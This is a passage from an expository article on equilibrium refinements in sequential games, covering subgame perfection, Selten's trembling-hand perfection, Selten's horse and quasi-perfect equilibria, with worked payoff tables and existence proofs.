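# Trembling-hand perfection and the tracing procedure: choosing among the Nash equilibria of sequential games

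## Why some Nash equilibria of sequential games are not credible

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing plans alone. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and when the players move in turn, some of these depend on threats that no sensible player would carry out. Reinhard Selten proposed trembling-hand perfection in 1975 to eliminate such equilibria. It keeps only those that survive small mistakes by the players. Selten also worked with John Harsanyi on the tracing procedure, which starts from the players' initial beliefs about one another and leads to one particular equilibrium.

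Trembling-hand perfection and the tracing procedure belong to non-cooperative game theory. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) credits Nash with distinguishing cooperative games, in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, from non-cooperative games, in which they cannot. A threat in a non-cooperative game is therefore credible only if the player would want to carry it out when the time came.

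### Trees, information and strategies

Theorists draw a sequential game as a tree, called its extensive form. Play starts at a single point, the root. At each fork one player chooses a branch, or chance does, and every end of the tree has a payoff for each player. A payoff is a number for how much the player values that outcome. Players can value things other than money, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* also mentions being the winner and feeling guilt.

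Chess players see every earlier move, but in some games people have to move without knowing everything that has happened. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, can be drawn as a tree in which Ann picks first and Bob picks second without seeing her choice. Bob could be at any of three points in the tree, one for each choice Ann could have made, and he can't tell which. These three points form one information set, and Bob has to choose the same way at all of them.

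Nearly all of the theory assumes perfect recall, which means that no player forgets what they once knew or did. A bridge partnership treated as one player violates this assumption, because the partner who bids second cannot see the cards the opening bid was based on.

A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes a choice at every information set where the player might have to move. Suppose a shopkeeper sees a rival open either a small or a large branch, and then either starts a price war or puts up with the newcomer. The shopkeeper has two choices at each of two information sets, and so has four pure strategies. A mixed strategy is a lottery over complete plans, such as one coin toss before the game between "price war in either case" and "put up with it in either case". A behaviour strategy has a separate lottery at each information set, such as one coin toss if the branch is small and another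 if it is large. The rival opens only one branch, so a price war has probability one half under both strategies. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, under perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that produces the same probabilities over the ends of the tree, whatever the other players do (van Damme 2002, *Strategic Equilibrium*).

The normal form of a game is a table with one row or column for each pure strategy and the payoffs in the cells. It leaves out the order of moves, as if every player chose a complete plan at the start. The table can also be very large, since a player with twenty information sets and two choices at each has more than a million pure strategies.

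### Nash equilibrium and weak dominance

A list of strategies s, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ, where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and s₋ᵢ is the list of everyone else's strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would rather have shown the other face. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with set probabilities.

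Van Damme gives the classical reason to expect players to end up in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a theory recommends a strategy to every player, and all the players know the theory. If the recommendations do not form a Nash equilibrium, at least one player does better by ignoring them, so the theory is self-defeating. A sound theory must therefore recommend a Nash equilibrium in every game, but this argument does not show that every Nash equilibrium is a sound recommendation.

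A Nash equilibrium may not be credible if it uses weakly dominated strategies. One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against everything the other players might do and strictly better against something. In a majority vote between two candidates, voting for the candidate you like more weakly dominates voting for the other, because your vote either has no effect on the result or makes the candidate you vote for win. Yet if three voters all prefer candidate A and all vote for B, that is a Nash equilibrium, since no single voter can change the result.

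### The entry game

A firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, the entrant gets 0 and the incumbent 2. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent either fights with ruinous prices, which leaves both firms with −1, or accommodates the newcomer, which gives both 1. The normal form, with the entrant's payoff first in each cell, is:

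| | Fight if entry occurs | Accommodate if entry occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

Two cells are Nash equilibria. In (Enter, Accommodate), the entrant earns 1 and would earn 0 by staying out, while the incumbent earns 1 and would earn −1 by fighting. In (Out, Fight), the entrant earns 0 and would earn −1 by entering, while the incumbent earns 2 whatever its plan, because nobody enters. The other two cells are not equilibria because the entrant would gain 1 by switching, to Out if the incumbent plans to fight and to Enter if it plans to accommodate.

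There are also mixed equilibria. If the entrant expects a fight with probability q, its expected payoff from entering is q(−1) + (1 − q)(1) = 1 − 2q, which is zero or less when q is at least one half. So Out, combined with any plan to fight with probability at least one half, is an equilibrium. There are infinitely many of these, and in all of them the entrant stays out.

The problem with (Out, Fight) is easier to see in the game tree than in the payoff table. Planning to fight leaves the incumbent's payoff unchanged only because the entrant stays out. Once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets −1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating, so a rational incumbent accommodates. The entrant can work this out in advance and should enter. In *Award ceremony speech*, the presentation of the 1994 Nobel prize in economics to Nash, Harsanyi and Selten, Mäler called such threats empty because the player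 has no interest in carrying them out when the occasion arises. Fight is also weakly dominated by Accommodate, because the two give the incumbent the same payoff against Out and Fight gives a lower one against Enter.

The incumbent would like to bind itself to fight, since a binding promise would keep the entrant out and raise its payoff from 1 to 2. But an incumbent with that power is playing a different game. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, recommends adding the commitment to the tree as an earlier move. The modeller then decides openly which promises the players can bind themselves to, instead of accepting every threat as credible.

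### Subgame perfection

Selten encountered this problem in the early 1960s while running laboratory experiments on a market with a few sellers and demand inertia, meaning that customers respond slowly to prices. The full game was too hard to analyse. Selten recalls in *Reinhard Selten* that a simplified version had a natural equilibrium but also many others, so he defined subgame perfection to say what was special about the natural one. His paper came out in 1965, and people have cited it almost exclusively for that definition.

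A subgame is a part of the tree that is a game in its own right. It starts at a single point, contains everything that can follow from there, and does not cut through any information set. A list of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it gives a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. The entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the part that begins once the entrant has come in. The second contains a single decision by the incumbent, whose only equilibrium choice is to accommodate. This requirement rules out (Out, Fight) and every mixed equilibrium in which the incumbent fights with positive probability, leaving only (Enter, Accommodate).

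When every player always knows where in the tree they are, backward induction finds the subgame perfect equilibria. It starts with the last decisions, finds the best choice at each, replaces each decision with the payoffs that choice leads to, and repeats until it reaches the root. If there are no ties in the payoffs, this leaves exactly one equilibrium. Every finite game has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium, even if the players cannot see all earlier moves.

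Backward induction can still be hard to believe, as Selten pointed out in 1978 with the chain store paradox. Suppose the incumbent owns shops in twenty towns and faces a different entrant in each, one after another, with the payoffs above and with everyone watching. In the last town there are no later entrants to deter, so the incumbent accommodates. The nineteenth entrant knows that a fight could not deter the twentieth, so the incumbent accommodates there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. The incumbent earns 20 in total. Most people feel that the incumbent should fight early on. If three fights deterred the remaining seventeen entrants, the incumbent would earn −3 + 34 = 31.

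According to van Damme, Selten concluded that a theory of perfect rationality may have limited relevance for how people act. Others blame the model. If the entrants allow even a tiny chance that the incumbent enjoys fighting, an ordinary incumbent has good reason to fight early to maintain that suspicion. The philosophical dispute is about what players should think after someone makes a move that backward induction rules out. Subgame perfection requires them to keep expecting rational play from that person. The economist Philip Reny objected that rationality can no longer be common ground once a player has visibly acted irrationally, while Robert Aumann defended the view that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction in games where everyone sees all moves. Reny's objection is strongest in long games, where players can reach some points only after many departures from the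 plan. It is weak in the one-shot entry game, because the incumbent's choice between payoffs of −1 and 1 does not depend on what it thinks of the entrant.

### Decisions that lie outside every subgame

Subgame perfection also has a narrower defect, unrelated to doubts about rationality. Suppose that in the entry game the entrant can come in from the north or from the south, and the incumbent learns that somebody has entered but not from which side. The payoffs are unchanged. The incumbent now moves at an information set with two nodes, and neither node can start a subgame, because a subgame cannot contain only part of an information set. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, including (Out, Fight), even though fighting entry from either side is as foolish as before.

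Selten's 1965 definition considers only subgames that start at a single point. At an information set with two points, the expected payoff of a choice depends on how likely each point is. If the players' strategies never reach that information set, its probability is zero, and Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. Rasmusen observes that in games with hidden moves or private information, the only subgame is often the entire game, in which case the test rules out no Nash equilibria.

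Van Damme gives an example in which the same table passes or fails depending on how one draws the tree. Ann can take a safe outcome worth 2 to each player, or she can go on to a round in which she picks Top or Bottom while Bob picks Left or Right. With one payoff that van Damme leaves open set to 0, the table is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
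| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Bob hears that Ann has turned down the safe outcome. The round that follows is then a subgame. In it, Top is better for Ann than Bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply to Top is Left. Ann therefore expects 3 from going on, and turns down the safe outcome. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Now suppose that Ann makes one choice among all three rows and Bob chooses without hearing anything. The payoff table is the same, but the only subgame is the whole game, so the Nash equilibrium (Safe, Right) is also subgame perfect. Ann prefers the 2 she gets from Safe to the 1 she could get by going on, and Bob gets 2 whether he chooses Left or Right. But Bob has no reason to plan on Right, because it is worse for him than Left against both Top and Bottom.

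Soon after 1965, Selten saw that subgame perfection does not rule out every unreasonable equilibrium. The best-known illustration is a three-player game, later named Selten's Horse, in which each player has exactly one information set. Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025) explain that the game has no subgame smaller than itself, so subgame perfection fails to rule out an unreasonable equilibrium. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten called the earlier use of the word "perfect" premature and renamed the old concept "subgame perfect". He now used "perfect" for a stricter concept, in which players can make small mistakes, so that every information set can be reached. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) instead requires each player to have explicit beliefs at every information set, reached or not, and to choose optimally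 from there on.

### Refinement and selection

Subgame perfection is a refinement, a condition that theorists add to Nash's to discard implausible equilibria. A refinement may leave one equilibrium or several. A selection rule is meant to pick a single equilibrium in every game, even when each candidate is sensible on its own.

A simple contest shows why one may need both trembling-hand perfection and the tracing procedure. Two people each choose to be tough or weak. Being weak gives a payoff of ½ whatever the other does. Being tough gives 1 against a weak opponent and 0 against a tough one. There are two pure equilibria, each with one tough player and one weak player, and a mixed one in which each player is tough half the time. Neither pure equilibrium rests on an empty threat, and both survive small mistakes. If a player who means to be weak slips with probability ε, the opponent still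 gets 1 − ε on average by being tough, which beats ½ as long as ε is below ½. Credibility therefore doesn't determine which player should give way.

The classical defence of Nash equilibrium supposes that a theory makes one recommendation that everybody knows. Van Damme points out that when a game has several equilibria, this argument works only if the theory also selects one. Harsanyi and Selten worked on that problem for about 18 years, by Selten's reckoning, before they published their general theory in 1988. Trembles refine the set of equilibria by exposing plans that look harmless only because nobody tests them. To select a single equilibrium, the tracing procedure starts with a prior, a belief about what the other players are likely to do. It then follows the players' best replies as the strategies actually in play gradually replace that belief, until the players settle on one equilibrium.

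## Trembling-hand perfection: equilibria that survive small mistakes

A foolish plan does not lower a player's payoff if play never reaches the information set where it applies. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten gives every available choice a small probability, whatever the player intends. Planning to fight then lowers the incumbent's expected payoff, because an entrant might come in by mistake. Van Damme explains that Selten treats complete rationality as the limiting case of incomplete rationality.

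### The perturbed game and its limit

The construction assigns a small positive number η(c) to every choice c at every information set, and the numbers at each information set must add up to less than 1. The perturbed game is the original game with the added rule that the player must make each choice c with probability at least η(c). For example, if a player has two choices with minimums of 0.01 and 0.02, the first can have any probability from 0.01 to 0.98.

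Selten explains these minimums as the result of momentary insanity. With probability ε the player at an information set loses control, and some unspecified psychological mechanism selects choice c with probability σ(c), which is always positive. If the player intends c with probability s(c), then c happens with probability (1 − ε)s(c) + εσ(c), so its minimum probability is η(c) = εσ(c). The chance of a lapse does not depend on what the player intended. Lapses at different information sets are independent, whether the sets belong to the same player or to different players.

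An equilibrium of the perturbed game is a list of behaviour strategies in which every choice has at least its minimum probability and no player can gain by changing the probabilities at one information set. Play reaches every information set with positive probability, so the expected payoff of every choice is well defined. Strategies that respect the minimums form an equilibrium exactly when every choice that is not a best reply has its minimum probability.

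Selten formalised this with the agent normal form, a table that assigns a separate agent to each information set. Each agent has the same payoffs as the player who moves there and treats that player's other decisions, including any trembles, as given. Applying trembles to whole plans instead of single moves can change which equilibria are perfect.

The last step is to take a sequence of perturbed games whose minimum probabilities all shrink to zero, and to pick one equilibrium from each game. If these equilibria converge to a list of strategies s, then s is a perfect equilibrium of the original game. Players who follow s make no mistakes; the trembles are only a way to find strategies that make sense when mistakes are possible but very rare.

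In the entry game, suppose the entrant comes in with probability e > 0, however small. The incumbent expects 2(1 − e) − e = 2 − 3e from fighting and 2(1 − e) + e = 2 − e from accommodating. Fighting yields 2e less, so the incumbent fights only with the minimum probability, δ. The entrant then expects (1 − δ) − δ = 1 − 2δ from entering, which is more than the 0 from staying out, so it enters with the maximum allowed probability. As the minimums vanish, the equilibrium converges to (Enter, Accommodate). This holds however the two firms' minimums compare, so every sequence of trembles leads to the same equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which the entrant stays out is trembling-hand perfect.

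Trembling-hand perfection deals just as easily with the version where the entrant can come from the north or the south, on which subgame perfection failed. If an entrant who means to stay out enters by mistake from the north with probability a and from the south with probability b, a plan to fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by 2(a + b). The incumbent doesn't need to know which side the entrant came from.

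Every perfect equilibrium is also subgame perfect, because players choose optimally, apart from their trembles, at every information set along the sequence, and by continuity their choices remain optimal in the limit. Trembles therefore do not resolve the chain store paradox. If the incumbent has fought nineteen entrants in a row, the twentieth must attribute this to nineteen independent trembles. If each tremble has probability one in a hundred, the probability of all nineteen is 10⁻³⁸, and most people would instead conclude that the incumbent prefers to fight.

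Theorists can also model trembles without assuming that players make mistakes. In *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, Dilmé (2025) perturbs the payoffs slightly and adds a small chance that a player is a behavioural type. For almost all payoffs, the equilibria that survive are the normal-form perfect ones, where trembles affect a player's choice of a whole plan.

### One suitable sequence is enough

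Selten's definition requires only that at least one sequence of vanishing trembles leads to the equilibrium. Failing the test is therefore much more informative than passing it. *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* concludes that an equilibrium that is not perfect cannot be a good prediction under any conceivable theory of improbable mistakes. An equilibrium that passes may still depend on a very odd pattern of mistakes.

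Some theorists find this too lenient and restrict the trembles. In Harsanyi and Selten's uniformly perfect equilibria, all mistakes are equally likely. In proper equilibria, mistakes that lose a player more are much rarer than those that lose less. Myerson showed in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* that the proper equilibria are a subset of the perfect equilibria, sometimes a strictly smaller one.

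### Two equivalent definitions

Checking an equilibrium against a family of perturbed games is laborious, and two equivalent definitions take less work. Both use completely mixed strategies, which give every available choice a positive probability.

Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, defines perfection through ε-perfect profiles. A strategy profile is ε-perfect if it is completely mixed and every choice that is not a best reply has a probability below ε. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of ε-perfect profiles as ε goes to zero. The other definition does not use ε. A profile s is perfect if some sequence of completely mixed profiles s¹, s², s³, … converges to s and each player's strategy in s is a best reply to every profile in the sequence. In a game tree, "best reply" here means the best choice at each information set separately.

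The proof that all three definitions agree goes round in a circle:

- Take an equilibrium of a perturbed game whose minimums are all below ε. A choice that is not a best reply has only its minimum probability, so the profile is ε-perfect.
- Now take ε-perfect profiles that converge to s as ε vanishes. If s gives a choice positive probability, then far enough along the sequence that choice has a probability above ε, so it must be a best reply there. Everything s uses is therefore a best reply to the later members of the sequence.
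- Finally, suppose s is a best reply to every member of a completely mixed sequence. For each choice that s never uses, set the minimum equal to its probability in sᵏ, the k-th profile. For the other choices set a tiny minimum. Then sᵏ goes above the minimums only on best replies, which makes it an equilibrium of that perturbed game, and the minimums vanish as k grows.

An example from Dán's lecture shows how quick the best-reply test is:

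| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

The pure Nash equilibria are (Top, Left), (Middle, Centre) and (Bottom, Right). If the column player chooses Centre with probability c and Right with probability r, the row player gets c + 2r from Middle, 2r from Bottom and 0 from Top. Middle is the only best reply whenever c is positive. The game is symmetric, so Centre is the only best reply for the column player, and (Middle, Centre) is the only perfect equilibrium.

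This result is uncomfortable because both players get 1 there and would get 2 at (Bottom, Right). The row player gains only c by moving away from Bottom, which is as small as the tremble itself, and a player who ignores gains of one part in a million has no reason to move. But the column player still faces a risk, because switching to Middle leaves the row player's payoff unchanged when the column player chooses Right, and it cuts the column player's payoff from 2 to 0.

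### Why a perfect equilibrium always exists

Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one perfect equilibrium. The first half of the proof shows that every perturbed game has an equilibrium. Once the minimum probabilities are fixed, each agent's permitted strategies form a closed, bounded set that is also convex, so any mixture of two permitted strategies is permitted. Whatever the others do, the agent has at least one best reply in this set, and any mixture of best replies is also a best reply. Payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, there is therefore a list of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others.

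For the second half, we let the minimums shrink to zero and pick one equilibrium at each step. These equilibria all lie in one closed and bounded set, so by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem they have a convergent subsequence. Its limit is perfect by definition.

The limit is also a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that in the limit a player makes some choice with positive probability although another choice has a higher payoff. Because payoffs are continuous, the first choice would also be worse in perturbed games far enough along the sequence, so the player would make it there only with the minimum probability allowed. These minimums go to zero, so the choice would have probability zero in the limit, a contradiction.

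The proof works with any family of minimum probabilities that shrink to zero, so every assumption about how trembles are distributed leads to at least one perfect equilibrium. Different assumptions can lead to different equilibria.

A game with a continuum of choices, however, can lack an equilibrium that avoids weakly dominated strategies, even if its payoffs are continuous. In van Damme's example, two players each name a number between 0 and ½, and each one's best reply is to name half the other's number. The only equilibrium is for both to name 0. But 0 is weakly dominated, because it always earns nothing, while any positive number earns something whenever the other player's number is positive.

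### Selten's horse

Player 1 chooses D (down) or C (continue). After C, player 2 chooses d or c, and c ends the game. After either D or d, player 3 chooses L or R without knowing which of the two happened. The payoffs for players 1, 2 and 3, in the version that Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten use in *Taming Selten's Horse with Impulse Response*, are:

| | Player 3 chooses L | Player 3 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
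| **Player 1 chooses D** | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses C, player 2 chooses d** | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 chooses C, player 2 chooses c** | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Player 3 does not move in the bottom row, so both cells in that row represent the same endpoint of the game tree. Some textbooks give player 2 a payoff of 3 instead of 2 after D and L, which makes no difference because player 2 does not move on that path.

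No subgame starts at player 2's move, because the part of the tree after it contains only one of the two points that player 3 cannot tell apart.

Let ℓ be the probability that player 3 chooses L, and q the probability that player 2 chooses c. The best replies are as follows:

- Player 1 expects 3ℓ from D and q + 4ℓ(1 − q) from C.
- Player 2, when called on to move, gets 1 from c and 4ℓ from d, and so is willing to choose c only if ℓ is at most ¼.
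- Player 3 gets 2 from L if player 1 chose D, and 1 from R if player 2 chose d. If D happens with probability x, and C followed by d with probability y, then L is worth 2x and R is worth y.

The game has two families of Nash equilibria. In the D equilibria, player 1 chooses D, player 3 chooses L, and player 2 plans c with probability q of at least ⅓. Player 1 gets 3 and would get q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q by choosing C, which is at most 3 when q is at least ⅓. In the C equilibria, player 1 chooses C, player 2 chooses c, and player 3 plans L with probability at most ¼.

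The D equilibria require player 2 to plan to choose c with probability at least ⅓, and this plan is optimal only because player 2 never has to move. If player 1 chooses C by mistake, player 3 still chooses L almost every time, so d is worth nearly 4 to player 2 and c is worth 1. In any equilibrium of a perturbed game that is close to a D equilibrium, player 2 therefore chooses c with only its minimum probability. That minimum goes to zero as the trembles shrink, so the probability of c cannot stay at ⅓ or more. This holds for every sequence of trembles, because the argument requires only that C have positive probability.

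Neugebauer and colleagues retell Selten's own reasoning, which does not mention trembles. If player 2 gets to move, player 1 must have chosen C, so player 2 can no longer believe that everybody is following a D equilibrium. If player 2 still expects L, the best reply is d.

In the C equilibria, player 3 never has to move, and whether player 3's plan makes sense depends on the relative likelihood of two mistakes. Suppose that D happens by mistake with probability 0.01, and C followed by a mistaken d with probability 0.02. Then L is worth 2 × 0.01 and R is worth 0.02, so player 3 is indifferent and can choose L with any probability ℓ up to ¼. Player 2 then has no reason to switch from c, and player 1 has no reason to switch from C, which gives about 1, to D, which gives at most ¾. Shrinking both mistakes in the same proportion gives the sequence that the definition requires. If d is more than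 twice as likely as D, player 3 strictly prefers R, which supports the equilibrium in which ℓ is 0.

The two-to-one ratio arises from the players' incentives, because the minimums in a perturbed game are only lower limits and players may go above them. Suppose all the minimums equal the same small ε. If player 2 chose d only with the minimum probability, player 3 would strictly prefer L, and player 2 would then want to choose d much more often. In the perturbed game's equilibrium both are indifferent, so player 3 chooses L with probability ¼ and player 2 chooses d with probability 2ε/(1 − ε), about twice the minimum. As ε vanishes, player 2's probability of d goes to zero and the equilibrium converges to (C, c) with ℓ = ¼.

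The trembles therefore determine which C equilibrium results. Equal minimums give ℓ = ¼, and a minimum for d well over twice the minimum for D gives ℓ = 0. The values in between need minimums in exactly the right ratio. All these equilibria are perfect, because each is the limit of equilibria along some sequence of shrinking trembles, and all give the payoffs (1, 1, 1).

The D equilibria give the players (3, 2, 2), so perfection again rules out the outcome that everyone prefers. Player 1 would choose D only if player 2 could be trusted to choose c after C, and player 2 cannot make that promise binding.

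Player 3's reasoning can also be stated as a belief, in Kreps and Wilson's terms. If mistakes occur in the ratio of two to one, player 3, when asked to move, believes that d is twice as likely as D. Van Damme reports that every perfect equilibrium is sequential, so Selten's existence proof covers sequential equilibria too. He also reports that for almost all payoffs in a given tree, the two concepts give the same equilibria. They can differ because a sequential equilibrium has to be optimal only in the limit, after the trembles have vanished. In Dán's game, where both players choose at the same time, (Bottom, Right) is sequential but not perfect.

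### Perfection and weakly dominated strategies

In the normal form, a perfect equilibrium never uses a weakly dominated strategy. Against a completely mixed profile, which gives every pure strategy positive probability, the dominating strategy has a strictly higher expected payoff, so the dominated one is never a best reply. This holds when players tremble over whole plans, but Blume and Meier (2019) point out in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that it can fail when players tremble at single moves in a game tree.

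The argument also applies to the three voters who all prefer candidate A but all vote for B. Suppose two of them each vote for A by mistake with probability δ. The third voter decides the result when exactly one of them makes this mistake, which happens with probability 2δ(1 − δ). The third voter therefore does better by voting for A than for B, so the equilibrium is not perfect.

With two players the converse also holds, so a Nash equilibrium in which neither strategy is weakly dominated is perfect. The proof uses the separating hyperplane theorem to show that a strategy that is not weakly dominated is a best reply to some completely mixed strategy τ of the opponent. In a Nash equilibrium it is also a best reply to the opponent's actual strategy, σ. With only one opponent, expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the strategy is a best reply to every mixture of σ and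 τ. Mixtures with positive weight on τ are completely mixed, and they converge to σ as that weight shrinks to zero. Doing the same for the other player gives the sequence of completely mixed strategies that perfection requires.

With three or more players, perfection requires more than avoiding weakly dominated strategies, and the horse is an example. Each player there has only one information set, so trembling plans and trembling moves are the same thing. The D equilibrium in which player 2 chooses c for certain is not perfect, even though none of its strategies is weakly dominated. D is better than C if player 3 chooses L and player 2 chooses c, L is better than R after D, and c is better than d if player 1 chooses C and player 3 chooses R.

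Choosing c makes sense for player 2 only if, when player 1 slips to C, player 3 also slips to R at least three-quarters of the time. But Selten's trembles are independent, so player 3's chance of slipping is tiny whatever player 1 has done. Van Damme states the general rule that a strategy is not weakly dominated exactly when it is a best reply to some completely mixed *correlated* strategy of the opponents, in which their choices may depend on a common cause. The two conditions coincide in two-player games because each player has only one opponent, so there are no choices to correlate.

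The same gap appears in games with no sequence of moves at all. Suppose two players each have a right choice that pays them 1 and a wrong one that pays them 0, whatever anybody else does. A third player chooses between plans A and B, with these payoffs:

| | Neither of the others errs | Exactly one errs | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Plan B** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Plan B is part of a Nash equilibrium because nobody errs in equilibrium, and both plans then give a payoff of 1. Plan A does not weakly dominate plan B, because B is better when both of the other players err. But if each of them errs independently one time in a hundred, A fails once in ten thousand plays and B fails about once in fifty. If errors are rarer, A fails even less often relative to B. Plan B would be the better choice if the other players usually erred together, say because a power cut affected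 both.

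## Which choices tremble: whole plans, single moves or only the opponents' moves

In the entry game and in Selten's horse, no player moves twice, so it makes no difference whether a tremble replaces a player's whole plan or a single move. When a player can move twice, this distinction matters, and so does whether players should take into account their own future trembles or only those of others.

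### Why each information set has its own agent

Suppose Ann can stop, which gives both players a payoff of 2, or continue. If she continues, Bob can quit, which gives both of them 0, or go on. If he goes on, Ann either shares, which gives her 3 and Bob 1, or spoils everything, which gives each of them −1.

| | Bob quits | Bob goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Continue, then share** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
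| **Continue, then spoil** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

By backward induction, Ann would share at the last move, so Bob would go on, and so Ann continues. In another Nash equilibrium, Ann stops and Bob plans to quit. Ann would get 0 by continuing, and Bob's plan doesn't lower his payoff because he never moves. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because if Ann did continue, Bob would get 1 less by quitting than by going on.

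Trembles over whole plans do not eliminate this equilibrium. Suppose Ann means to stop, but slips into "continue, then spoil" one time in a hundred and into "continue, then share" one time in a thousand. Going on then gives Bob an expected gain of 0.001 × 1 and an expected loss of 0.01 × 1, so he prefers to quit. Ann prefers to stop, since Bob goes on only by mistake. Both preferences hold as all the trembles shrink toward zero in proportion, so the equilibrium is normal-form perfect.

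These trembles are strange because the mistake that makes Ann continue usually makes her spoil too, even though she decides again at that point and would get 4 more by sharing. In the agent normal form, one agent decides whether Ann stops and another decides whether she shares, and they tremble independently. The second agent shares except for rare trembles, so Bob goes on, and Ann's first agent therefore continues.

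Selten argued in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that the normal form is inadequate for this purpose because it doesn't show which equilibria are subgame perfect. The same table can come from a tree with a subgame or from one without, as in the earlier game with Ann's safe outcome.

*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives the value of choice a at information set h in the agent normal form as V(a) = Uᵢ(b with a at h). Here b is the list of everyone's behaviour strategies and Uᵢ is the expected payoff of the player who moves at h. Everything else in b stays fixed, including the same player's later moves and any trembles in them.

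### Fearing one's own next mistake

Ganzfried analyzes a small game tree adapted from one by the game theorists Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. One player chooses Out, for a payoff of 1, or In. After In, the same player chooses G, for a payoff of 1, or B, for a payoff of 0. The other player never moves and loses whatever the first player wins.

Let p be the probability of In and q the probability of B after In. The expected payoff is (1 − p) + p(1 − q) = 1 − pq. If single moves tremble, q is always above zero, so In is worth 1 − q, which is less than the 1 from Out. The player therefore chooses In only by mistake, and Out followed by a plan to choose G is the only extensive-form perfect equilibrium. This holds however small q is, even at one in a billion.

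When the trembles are over whole plans, (In, G) survives as well as Out. The four plans are (Out, G), (Out, B), (In, G) and (In, B), with payoffs of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Ganzfried gives them probabilities in the proportions η, η, 1 and η². When η is 0.01, the player carries out (In, G) about 98 per cent of the time and (In, B) about once in ten thousand plays. As η shrinks, all the probability goes to (In, G). It is a best reply at every step, because a player who succeeds in choosing it is certain to get 1.

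Which answer is better depends on what a tremble is. If it is a real risk of error, Out is clearly right. Someone who can collect a refund today, or the same refund tomorrow with a slight risk of forgetting, should collect it today. But if trembles are only a device for checking that plans make sense away from the expected path, the case against In is weak, because a rational player who reaches the second decision chooses G and knows this beforehand.

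### Counting only other people's mistakes

Trembles at single moves cause more trouble when the player can rely on somebody else instead. In a game tree that Blume and Meier discuss, one player can keep a decision or hand it to a second player. Whoever decides picks either a good option, which gives both players a payoff of 1, or a bad one, which gives both 0.

Suppose the first player would pick the bad option by mistake 2 per cent of the time, and the second player 1 per cent of the time. Keeping the decision then has an expected payoff of 0.98, and handing it over 0.99. The ranking stays the same however many times both error rates are halved, so handing the decision over is part of an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Yet handing over is weakly dominated by keeping the decision and picking the good option, which yields 1 whatever the second player would have done, while handing over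 yields 1 only if the second player picks well. Blume and Meier point out that the first player is surer of the other person's play than of her own.

Eric van Damme proposed quasi-perfect equilibrium as a remedy in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984). Players allow for the past and future mistakes of others and for their own past mistakes, any of which may have led them to an unexpected point in the tree. They do not expect to make mistakes themselves from there on.

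A completely mixed profile is ε-quasi-perfect if, at every information set, each choice with a lower value than another has a probability of at most ε. The value of a choice is the most the player could still get after it by playing flawlessly against the other players' trembling strategies. A quasi-perfect equilibrium is a limit of ε-quasi-perfect profiles as ε goes to zero. *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* (Pimienta and Shen, 2010) gives this definition.

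In the hand-over game, keeping the decision is now worth 1 and handing it over is worth 0.99, so the player keeps it. In Ann and Bob's game, Bob still expects Ann to share, because sharing is her best choice at her second move, so (Stop, Quit) is not quasi-perfect.

A quasi-perfect equilibrium never uses a weakly dominated strategy. At a player's last information sets, every choice the equilibrium uses is a best reply to opponents who give every available choice a positive probability. One step earlier, the player's choice is best given that optimal continuation, and so on back to the first move. The whole plan is therefore a best reply to completely mixed opponents, which a weakly dominated plan can never be. The same argument shows that every quasi-perfect equilibrium is normal-form perfect. In the Out/In tree, however, quasi-perfection allows In as well as Out, because the player ignores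 their own possible slip to B.

### Mertens's voting game

Some games have no equilibrium that is both extensive-form perfect and quasi-perfect. Mertens (1995) showed this in *Two examples of strategic equilibrium* with a two-player game in which the players' dominant strategies form an equilibrium that is not extensive-form perfect.

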